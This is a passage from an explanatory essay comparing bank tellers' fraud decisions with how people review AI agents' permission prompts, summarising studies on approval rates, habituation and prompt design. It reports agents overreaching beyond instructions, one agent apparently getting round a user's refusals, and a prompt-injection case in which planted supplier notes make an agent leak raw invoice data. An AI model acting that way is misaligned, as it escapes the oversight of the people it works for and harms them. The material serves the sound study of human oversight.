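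Reimbursement might even make a teller less careful, because approving a doubtful payment may feel less harmful if she expects the customer to get the money back. But scams cause distress even when victims get a refund. In a survey by the regulator, 49% of victims said they trusted other people less afterwards, and 21% felt depressed or anxious.

The rules also don't cover cash. If a fake police officer sends a customer to withdraw £20,000, she has no claim under them, though the bank may have other reasons to stop her. Researchers could use this exclusion to test whether liability affects how staff behave. They could send trained actors into branches with the same suspicious story, asking for cash on half the visits and a domestic transfer on the rest. If staff asked more questions about the transfers, that would suggest the rules had influenced them, provided staff hadn't already treated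 the two differently before October 2024.

The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026), its response to the evaluation, schedules a formal consultation for December 2026. The consultation would be a good time to require firms to count the legitimate payments they delay, because a rule that charges banks for wrong approvals without measuring wrong refusals could lead them to refuse too many payments. Firms gave the evaluators no comparable figures on how many payments they held or how many of those were legitimate. One firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before", and another worried about businesses that couldn't pay their staff.

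### Protecting staff who report

The United States has tried to make acting on a suspicion less risky. The Senior Safe Act of 2018 protects banks and other financial firms from liability when they report suspected exploitation of older customers to the authorities, as KFF Health News explains. To qualify, a firm must train its staff. The Act also protects some trained individuals, mainly supervisors, compliance and legal staff, brokers and advisers, if they report in good faith and with reasonable care. Ordinary tellers aren't among them, so their safest course is to escalate.

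The Act's immunity addresses the kind of legal worry that stopped some British bank workers from reporting, but it covers the report and not a refusal or delay. A bank could report its suspicions about a payment like Ms. W's and still send the wire, and the authorities might not read the report until the money was gone. A bank that wants to stop the payment has to rely on other powers, such as the state hold laws.

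Immunity also doesn't remove the other drawbacks of reporting. A teller still has to find time to explain her suspicion to a supervisor, who may think less of her if it comes to nothing, as the audit seniors did of Sam.

### When people report too much

American banks also have to report suspected money laundering and other crimes to the Treasury, but in this case the usual imbalance is reversed. A bank can face a large fine for failing to report, while a needless report brings no complaint, because the law forbids the bank to tell the customer about it. Compliance officers can protect themselves most easily by reporting anything that might later look suspicious.

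*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), by the economist Előd Takáts, models banks that report suspicious transactions to the government, which uses the reports to decide what to investigate. In the model, banks report weaker suspicions as fines for missed cases rise, and beyond a certain point the extra reports make the whole set less informative.

Suppose the fear of a fine makes the invented reviewer lower her criterion, so that she reports 16 frauds and about 700 legitimate requests instead of 12 and about 200. If investigators have time to examine only 100 of her reports and can't tell which are the most serious, they will find between five and six frauds among the original reports but only about two among the larger set.

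The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). Those banks filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports in 2017. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to further contact from law enforcement. The institute wants lighter reporting rules, and the figure understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search them without contacting the bank. But the banks could have learned very little from the other 96% about which suspicions were worth reporting.

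Takáts suggests lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report. The fee would discourage needless reports, but it could also discourage a small bank from reporting a real crime. A simpler step would be to have reviewers state how likely they think it is that a request is bad. Investigators could then start with the strongest suspicions and later tell reviewers how often their estimates were right. This would work only if the bank didn't punish a reviewer who gave a 10% estimate for a request that turned out to be fraudulent, since otherwise she would soon learn to give every request a high estimate.

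## What people do when an AI agent asks for approval

Users of coding agents approve nearly every request, even though they have reason to be careful about both refusing harmless actions and approving harmful ones. People who use an AI agent often bear the consequences themselves, because a needless refusal holds up their own work and a bad approval may delete their own files. A teller's decisions mainly affect other people, by delaying their business when the teller refuses a payment or losing their money when the teller approves a fraud.

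### When an agent asks, and what the prompt shows

Coding agents write and test software, often on the user's computer and with the same access as the user. The program that runs the agent determines which actions need approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares how six of these programs treat files by default.

| Coding agent | Files in the user's project | Files elsewhere on the computer |
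|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks before changing them | Asks |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before changing them | Refuses access |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks before changing them | Refuses access |
| Codex CLI | Allows access | Asks before reading, refuses changes |
| OpenCode | Allows access | Asks |
| Cursor | Allows access | Allows access |

These settings cover only the agent's built-in tools for handling files. Agents can also run shell commands, which are lines of text that can start any program on the computer. Most of the six programs compare each command with a list of patterns, then run it, block it or show the user a permission prompt. The prompt displays the command, often with an option to skip the prompt for similar commands in the future.

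The text of a command may reveal very little about its effects. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever instructions the file setup.py contains. Zhong and colleagues also describe how an ordinary command for building a program could start a malicious component that reads the user's login keys. A reviewer who read every word of that approval prompt would find nothing suspicious. Asking the agent wouldn't help much either, because it has no more information than the reviewer about what the component will do.

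The same researchers analysed 290 public reports in which agents misused their access to files, or could have. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had not told the user enough (a few reports involved both). In most of these cases, users who were more willing to refuse would have made little difference, because they either saw no request or saw one with little in it to notice. The reports can't show how often prompts fail, since people don't usually report the ones that worked.

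Researchers have proposed many alternatives. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

### Anthropic's planted test

In August 2026 Anthropic replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts with an automated check by default on several subscription plans. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change by reporting that users had approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval.

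Like any approval rate, the 97% figure doesn't show whether users were careless. The figure for plans is more informative because it shows that users of the same agent are quite willing to say no to it. But people may reject a plan just because they prefer a different design, and they lose little by doing so when the work hasn't started.

The 97% also leaves out requests that users never saw. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically approved some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts turned off. The least patient reviewers therefore contribute few or no decisions to the figure.

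Anthropic got better evidence from a planted test. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and told them only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts. Once in each session, Anthropic changed the text of a prompt to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. The automated check stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands.

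Anthropic was arguing for that check when it published these results. The testers had nothing at stake. A programmer who might lose a week's work could well read more carefully than a paid tester, though one with a deadline might read less carefully. Anthropic did not publish how many harmless commands the testers refused, so we can't calculate how well they distinguished harmful commands from harmless ones.

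The published account also doesn't say whether the 910 testers who approved the command had noticed the danger. Anthropic thinks many users click through prompts by reflex, and any testers who did so would have missed it. But some may have read the command, found it odd and assumed it was safe to run in a test environment.

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, in which people respond less to something they see repeatedly. It also resembles how baggage screeners miss more threats when threats are rare. A break might restore attention lost to habituation, but dangerous commands would still be rare.

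Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. This would matter less if Anthropic chose when to plant each command at random, regardless of the tester's speed, but a slow tester might still never reach the fiftieth prompt.

### Eighteen actions described in plain language

People refuse agents much more often in some conditions than in others. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. They saw 18 actions, each described in plain language. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions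 to help with a travel budget.

One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Those rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8 by the standard formula, so the group could tell the two kinds of action apart fairly well.

Yan's participants had a catch rate more than four times that of Anthropic's testers, but the two studies differ in many ways. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions instead of commands and answered only 18 prompts, which took them less than two and a half minutes in total. More than a third of what they saw was overreach, whereas the testers saw one dangerous command in a session. Plain language may explain the higher catch rate, but these two studies can't establish that.

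Another group of 35 people set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Their rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who had to decide on everything. This suggests that too many prompts were not the main reason people approved overreach, since fewer prompts should then have led to more refusals.

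The table shows how often each group approved each act of overreach.

| Overreach | Approved by people asked about every action | Approved by people whose own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Calling the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Adding $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently deleting an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Reading recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
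| Posting publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buying a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Reading private messages | 35% | 74% |

The right-hand column leaves out people who had chosen "never" for that kind of action. They were probably the most cautious, so their absence makes the group look more permissive. But this can't explain the whole gap, because even after counting everything the "never" rules blocked, 148 of the group's 245 acts of overreach (60%) went through.

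A third group of 44 people worked with an automatic reviewer that approved eight necessary actions and sent them the other ten. Overreach made up 70% of the prompts this group saw, compared with 39% for people who decided on every action. Research on rare targets suggests that this group would refuse more of the overreach. They approved 46% of it, slightly more than the people who decided on every action, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Eighteen prompts may be too few for either fatigue or rarity to have much effect.

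Yan put some later participants in the group that wrote rules instead of assigning them at random. The result was similar among the first 94 people, whom the software assigned at random. Those with rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those asked about everything (95% confidence interval about 10 to 40 points). Only 16 of the 94 had written rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

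Yan didn't ask participants why they approved. Those who chose "ask" may have felt they had already taken a precaution, just as a teller who has warned a customer can find it easier to send the money. Participants may also have welcomed some of the overreach. Nearly everybody let the assistant call the airport, which many people would be glad to have done for them. Excluding that call, participants who were asked about every action blocked 68% of the overreach.

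A participant who approved the lounge pass because it sounded pleasant hadn't missed a danger or ignored a suspicion. The money wasn't real, so approving the purchase cost participants nothing. Yan's percentages therefore measure how often people let an agent go beyond its instructions, which isn't always a mistake. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

### Where programmers' checks fell short

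To find out why people miss a bad request, researchers need to observe what reviewers do before approving it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 programmers as each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two, the agent's code contained an error that the basic tests supplied with the task didn't reveal. The programmers were approving finished work rather than single actions, but the researchers could see every test they ran and every question they asked.

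They found and fixed the error in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. The other 43 ended at different points.

| How far the programmer got | Number of misses |
|---|---|
| Ran only the basic tests | 6 |
| Made further checks, but not for any particular problem | 23 |
| Checked for a particular problem, but not the real one | 5 |
| Saw a result that revealed the error, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
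| Recognised the error, but didn't fix it successfully | 4 |

In at most four of these misses, the programmer seems to have handed in work they had found to be wrong, and they may have believed they had fixed it. The programmers also rated their confidence that each solution met the requirements, and in 34 of the 43 misses they gave it 4 or 5 out of 5. In some of the other nine, the programmer may have had doubts and handed the work in anyway, although a middling score is weak evidence of suspicion.

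Most of the programmers tried to check the agent's work. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero, but a programmer would have to consider refunds as a possible source of error to think of that test.

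Some programmers asked the agent to check its own code, but such a check may repeat the original mistake, like the barcode scan that reassured the nurse Brooke Levitt. Skill helped more, with beginners fixing 17% of the hidden errors and advanced programmers fixing 57%, although there were only six people in the first group and seven in the second.

An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed the tests. They fixed 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive because only six people contributed to the second figure.

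### Warnings and what people noticed

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warnings help people notice that an agent is misleading them. The researchers secretly tampered with an agent, then had 303 people use it for everyday and professional tasks. Of those who saw a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed anything wrong, compared with 20.0% of those who saw a small reminder beside every answer and 25.0% of those who got a pop-up that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious.

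These figures likely overstate how much the participants noticed, because the researchers asked them only after the tasks whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing. The differences between the warnings are also hard to judge, because the paper reports group sizes of about 100 each in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another.

Even when a pop-up appeared at the suspicious moment, three quarters of participants later reported nothing unusual. They may have dismissed the pop-up as routine. Some people who had missed the problem said the warnings made them feel safer, apparently because they took this as a sign that the system was well protected. A warning can therefore reduce suspicion if people see it as part of the product.

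Li and colleagues also report an "awareness-action gap", but it doesn't show anyone overriding a suspicion. It compares how serious participants thought an error would be with how often they noticed problems. Participants rated a medical task as the one where an error would be most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed only 7.3% of the problems in it. People can know that a medical error would be serious without suspecting that the report in front of them contains one. Across the nine tasks, people noticed problems somewhat more often where they rated errors as more serious.

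This pattern fits automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little checking. Li and colleagues argue that people who give an agent a task think mainly about whether the task is finished, whereas people who get an unexpected email may first wonder whether it is safe. Like that email, a bank customer's request comes from outside, so a teller may start out warier than an agent's user.

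### How careful people are after months of use

Laboratory sessions last about an hour, which is too short to observe habits that form over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who reviewed changes that coding agents proposed to publicly available software. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The number of comments they wrote on the code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews.

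Approval of human-written changes to the same software fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. The agents' changes didn't get smaller either. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits the results best, and they point to the drop in comments as a sign of less effort. But better code also needs fewer comments, and all four main agents received updates during the study. The researchers had no measure of code quality, so they couldn't rule out that reviewers were right to approve more of the agents' code.

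Some programmers admit to becoming less careful with permission prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who used agents at work and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission prompts, about 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher because people tend to describe their own habits favorably.

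The interviewees' reasons for approving requests had more to do with time pressure and repetition than with the agent's feelings. One said that reading every prompt "kind of defeats the point of being faster", since he had to click something every ten seconds. Another described having three hours to deliver some work and deciding not to read anything. A third worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so alike that he "stopped caring".

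Approving a request without reading it can be reasonable. Suppose that careful reading takes 20 seconds, worth 30 cents of a programmer's time, and stops half of the harmful commands, each of which would do $1,000 of damage. Reading is then worthwhile only if more than about one command in 1,700 is harmful. If a harmful command would do $1 million of damage, the threshold falls to about one in 1.7 million. It makes sense to focus on the dangerous kinds of command. In the survey, 77% of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to change or delete files or to gain extra privileges.

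Approving prompts is only one way to supervise an agent. Of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 69% stepped in to redirect or stop the agent while it worked, and 52% checked the result at the end. Checking at the end is enough only if somebody can undo the damage, so it comes too late if the agent has sent a password to a stranger.

Knowing about the dangers of agents doesn't seem to make people review requests more closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was 70% among those who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long each person had used agents, which could have affected both what they had heard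 and what they approved. For most types of action, developers working on systems whose failure could injure someone also approved without close review more often than other developers did.

This awareness is about agents in general rather than the command on the screen. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, the 63% of people who doubted that agents always do what they say they are doing were also expressing a general doubt. Someone can believe that agents sometimes delete the wrong files without having a particular reason to suspect the next request.

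A user who approves a request unread has decided beforehand not to look at it, so the approval doesn't fit well with any of the three kinds of wrong approval: missing a warning sign, explaining it away or overriding a suspicion. It is closer to the Clorox case, in which help-desk workers allegedly skipped the identity check.

### Whether a machine is easier to refuse

An AI agent should be easier to refuse than a person, because a refusal can't hurt or insult it. In the formula for the refusal threshold, the discomfort of refusing, s, should therefore be close to zero. Most studies of how people respond to requests from machines have used robots, and the results are mixed.

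*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews some of this work. In one experiment, people doing a tedious computer task protested more when a robot ran the session than when a human did. They may have felt freer to object to a machine, though people can protest and still comply. Another study found that people were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot. In several experiments, making the robot more humanlike had no significant effect on compliance, but in another study people obeyed a robot security guard more often when it seemed more human to them.

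*A Matter of Height* (2025) tested compliance with a request that could hardly benefit participants. They had just learned that the experiment was over when a robot brought in a tablet with an invitation to fill in a 300-question questionnaire. The researchers measured compliance by how many questions participants agreed to answer. The experiment compared a tall robot with a short one and had no human requester, so it can't show whether people find it easier to refuse a machine than a person.

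In the experiment most relevant to suspicion, *Piggybacking robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017), a robot outside a locked student dormitory asked passers-by to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people on their own did so, compared with 10 of 14 groups. When the robot was carrying cookies and appeared to be making a delivery, 76% of people on their own let it in. A plausible errand apparently made people more likely to agree.

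Of the 15 individuals and groups who recognised that the robot might be a bomb threat, 87% helped it in anyway. They were just as likely to open the door as people who hadn't thought of a bomb. This comes closest to showing that people override their suspicions when a machine makes the request, but the sample is small, and the researchers learned about the suspicions in interviews afterwards. According to *automaton we trust*, an article from Harvard's engineering school, only one person stopped to consider whether the robot was authorised to enter, so some of the others may have thought of the danger only when asked about it.

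The groups' greater willingness may reflect diffusion of responsibility, as in the seizure experiment. But groups may also have been less afraid of the robot, or more inclined to treat it as a joke. A permission prompt normally appears to one person, so the group effect in the dormitory probably matters less for agents than the effect of the plausible errand.

When an agent asks for approval, it is working on a task the user gave it. The user wants the task finished, which can encourage approval in much the same way as not wanting to offend a customer. Suppose denying a harmless command delays a programmer by ten minutes while the agent tries something else, and approving a harmful one leads to repairs that take two hours. The refusal threshold is 10/(10 + 120), or about 8%. If colleagues do most of the repairs and the programmer loses only half an hour, the threshold rises to 25%. A user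 who bears both the delay and the repairs on a personal project may bear only the delay at work.

Refusing may also achieve less than the user expects. One person whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed denied several requests from a coding agent. The agent eventually stopped asking but carried on with the task, and he thought it had found a way around his refusals. Agents commonly try another method when a user blocks the first one, which is useful if the new method is safe, but this user couldn't tell whether it was. The Chase branch had a similar problem when its customer went to another branch.

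Like Hofling's nurses with an unfamiliar drug, programmers may have little basis for objecting to code they could not have written. One participant in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues understood what the program should produce "but not all of the implementation", so he accepted the code and ran the tests. Having no specific objection was enough for him to defer to the agent, even if he wasn't in awe of it.

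Other causes apply to AI agents with even less adjustment. Rare dangers are as likely to raise a reviewer's criterion for requests from software as for requests from customers. Reviewers also relax when they think something else will catch a mistake. Three of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed paid less attention when the agent worked in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer meant to limit any damage. That is sensible as long as the sandbox works and contains nothing valuable.

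Fear of giving offence is therefore the cause we would least expect to carry over to requests from AI agents, but nobody has measured how much it does. Researchers could test this directly by showing two groups the same plain-language request, telling one group that it came from a colleague and the other that it came from an agent, and comparing how many people refused. They would need to include some requests that help with the participant's own task and some that don't, because otherwise it would be hard to separate politeness from the wish to finish the task.

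### Doubts that nobody recorded in time

None of these studies asked people how suspicious they were of an agent's request before they approved or refused it, and apparently no published study has. Anthropic recorded the decision, and Yan also recorded some general preferences beforehand. Li and colleagues asked people afterwards what they had noticed. Dissanayake and colleagues came closest, because the programmers' tests and messages show what they had found before they handed in their work. In that study, most misses happened because the programmers didn't find the problem. The same may not be true of permission prompts, since the programmers spent several minutes on each task and someone answering a prompt may spend a second.

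Adding one question to Anthropic's planted test could show how many people approve a dangerous command despite suspecting it. Half of the testers would say how likely each command was to do harm before allowing or denying it, for the planted command and a few harmless ones. The other half would decide without being asked, because the question might make people read more carefully. If 250 testers approved the dangerous command after answering, the researchers could estimate the share who had thought it might well do harm to within about six percentage points.

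## What an approval request should show and which answers it should offer

A permission prompt usually shows only the agent's next action, which can look harmless even when it completes something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". An attacker has planted instructions in one supplier's note, and they lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

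The user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. A reviewer who reads the whole prompt has no reason to be suspicious, because the problem is where the file's contents came from. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as an email to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself.

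### Four versions of the same prompt

To test what reviewers need to see, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four prompt designs. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions, which gave 960 decisions. The scenarios involved email, shared documents and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps.

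The simplest design gave a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as which file would go to whom. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of what the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but combined them to state the consequence of the action. In the invoice example, the reviewer was told that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. The reviewer still had to decide whether that broke the instruction.

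| What the prompt showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 68% | 23 seconds |
| Details, instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 77% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 82% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Wrong approvals fell from 39 of 120 with the log to 29 of 120 with a statement of the consequence. After adjusting for the kind of task and other differences, the estimated benefit was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points fewer wrong approvals to 3.8 points more, so the statement may be no better than the log at preventing them. If the true benefit is about 8 points, a new experiment would need roughly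 90 people per design, instead of 20, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

People who saw more information also refused more harmless actions, so part of the fall in wrong approvals came from a greater readiness to refuse. By the standard formulas, sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people told harmful actions from harmless ones, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the stated consequence. The criterion, which is lower when people refuse more readily, fell from about 0.75 to 0.19. If people who saw the short description had refused harmless actions as often as those who saw the consequence, they would have stopped about 57% of the harmful ones instead of 45%. Those who saw the consequence stopped 76%, so better judgement accounts for more than half of the gain.

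Harmful actions are much rarer in ordinary use than in this experiment. Suppose 20 requests in 10,000 are harmful and people behave as the volunteers did. Stating the consequence instead of giving the short description would stop about 6 more harmful actions, but also about 580 more harmless ones. The change is worthwhile only if a wrong approval does at least 94 times as much damage as a wrong refusal, even before counting the extra 17 seconds per prompt. Leaking a company's invoices might well be that bad, but renaming the wrong file isn't, so stating the consequence makes sense mainly for serious actions.

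Stating the consequence did not help when the violation depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such actions with the log and 7 of 30 with the statement. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and the researchers suggest adding a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

### The principles behind the fourth design

Hossain and colleagues based the fourth design on four principles:

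1. Quote the user's original instruction word for word, so that the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
2. Show the exact action that will run, taken from the software's own record instead of the agent's description, and check again if the details change after approval.
3. State the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps that matter to it.
4. Link every claim to the events behind it, and show any missing evidence as missing.

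The third principle requires software that tracks where data has been. The researchers' monitor links each new file to everything the agent used to make it, so report.csv stays linked to the raw invoices even if the agent copied only part of them. In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations and 5 of 120 harmless actions. It reported having too little evidence to judge another 6 violations and missed the remaining 7. It flagged 69 of 80 cumulative violations when the record of the agent's actions was complete, but only 51 when the record was incomplete.

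When the monitor misses something, its statement may falsely reassure a reviewer who trusts it. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the experiment didn't test whether people would notice a wrong one. The fourth principle is meant to reduce this risk, but a reviewer in a hurry may not open the links.

If the monitor is confident that an action breaks the user's instruction, the software can block it without asking a person. When the researchers blocked every action that the monitor flagged or could not judge, one agent carried out harmful actions in 6 of 120 runs instead of 52, and another in 7 instead of 58. Each agent completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks. The researchers suggest sending the uncertain cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing, but they did not test this.

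### Clearer displays can create false confidence

Making an agent's work easier to review does not necessarily help people find its mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used the system described in *Magentic-UI* (2025), an experimental agent that browses the web, lets users edit its plan and asks before taking actions it can't reverse.

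In the first study, participants used the agent's ordinary display, a long list of its steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent had estimated the youth price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three users noticed.

Three participants voiced concerns about how the agent was working but decided not to check. One saw that the agent was not on the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." It is rare to have a record of someone doubting an agent and setting the doubt aside, and this one exists because participants were thinking aloud as they worked. Only an imaginary family's ticket prices were at stake, so the remark doesn't show that people would do the same with their own money.

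The second study compared three summaries of finished work. People caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, because the steps can look sensible even when the agent carried one out badly.

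For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. People who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 seconds with the ordinary one. But the reported averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one.

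The new display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent reported meeting, even if the report was wrong. The ticks may have caused some of the extra confidence. In the invoice experiment, where the prompt drew on a separate record, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better when the prompt stated the consequence than when it showed the log. A designer therefore shouldn't take users' confidence as evidence that a prompt works. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers' confidence hardly changed from task to task, even though their success at finding errors varied.

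### When in a task to ask

Many agents that browse the web or edit documents ask people to check only the finished result. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise such agents. When the result was wrong, the participants usually searched through the steps for the first mistake, explained the correction and waited while the agent redid everything from that point.

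Zhou and colleagues developed a method for choosing checkpoints that minimise the total time this takes. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake spoils all the later steps. If the user checks after k steps, the average number of steps to redo is

k − (p + p² + … + pᵏ)

ignoring any new mistakes in the repeated steps. In the researchers' shopping task, p was 0.875 and there were eight steps of about 20 seconds each. With one check at the end, the agent would have to redo about 3.4 steps on average. Adding a check halfway reduces this to 2.2 steps and saves about 24 seconds, so the extra check is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. It also leaves the user fewer steps to search for the mistake.

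In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Checks at the recommended points cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them to a single check at the end. The checks reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early, but increased it slightly when the mistake came late.

The experiment measured time and preference, and the agent could always redo a faulty step. Redoing a step doesn't help once the agent has emailed the invoices. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks only after doing something irreversible, the interaction is "notification rather than control". However reliable an agent usually is, it has to ask before taking an irreversible action.

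The approval request also should not come too early. If it had appeared when the agent copied the invoice rows, the reviewer might have seen nothing wrong with making a working file. The violation becomes clear only when the reviewer knows both what the file contains and where it is going.

### Approving a plan and approving each action

Asking a user to approve a plan is most useful for catching misunderstandings. In 76 of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues studied, the agent pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. A plan might have revealed some of these mistakes before the agent acted. People seem willing to object at that stage, since Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw.

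But a plan can't describe things that the agent hasn't yet encountered. The plan for the invoices would have been to compare them, write a summary and send it to the auditor, as the user wanted. The attacker's note affected the work only after the agent had started. Someone who approves a general plan also can't catch a wrong detail that the agent fills in later, such as the date of a hotel booking.

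Taking part in the planning doesn't necessarily teach people when to trust the agent, either. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying by credit card. Being involved in planning and execution helped people correct faulty plans and failed steps, though in some tasks it made the plans worse. It did not make them better at judging when to trust the results, perhaps because faulty plans looked plausible. Agents have improved greatly since then, so bad plans are probably rarer, but those that remain may be harder to recognise.

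The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) mostly gave agents fairly small tasks, which made the work easier to check afterwards. In a day-long task, the agent will make many more decisions that no opening plan could cover.

A sensible system would therefore use both kinds of approval. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests that low-risk browsing may need only a log and a later check, while high-impact actions generally need a preview or explicit approval. The later prompt can also show the step from the approved plan, "send summary", beside the actual effect, "send a file built from raw invoice rows", so that the reviewer can see the difference without remembering the plan.

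### Answers between allow and deny

A reviewer who notices the raw rows may still not want to press "deny", because the auditor is waiting and the file may need only a small correction. Some of the systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed offer "always", "once" and "never". These answers differ in how long the decision lasts, but each requires the user to allow or deny the action now. In the first aquarium study, four of the 12 participants wanted an alternative to accepting or rejecting what the agent proposed.

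Five other answers address different causes of wrong approval.

| Answer | Cause it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the request | Pressure to answer immediately | Inferred from banks and advice experiments |
| Ask the agent why | Not understanding the request | Some users do this, but its effect on wrong approvals is untested |
| Run it on a copy | A prompt that doesn't reveal the effects | Tested with AI agents, but without human reviewers |
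| Allow once, with an undo | Discovering the harm only afterwards | Undo tested with AI agents, and second thoughts tested in advice experiments |
| Send it to someone else | Lacking the knowledge or authority to decide | Inferred from banks and pharmacies |

**Hold the request.** The evidence for holds comes mostly from the lottery experiments, in which people chose better once the adviser had left. The American laws on suspicious payments support holds less directly. With an AI agent, a hold would mainly relieve time pressure, and the agent could work on another part of the task in the meantime.

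Reviewers may use a hold to put off an approval they are going to give anyway. Yan's participants did something similar when they chose "ask" and then approved most of the overreach. A hold should therefore come with something to check, such as the contents of the attachment. Otherwise the reviewer will return with the same doubt and less time before the deadline.

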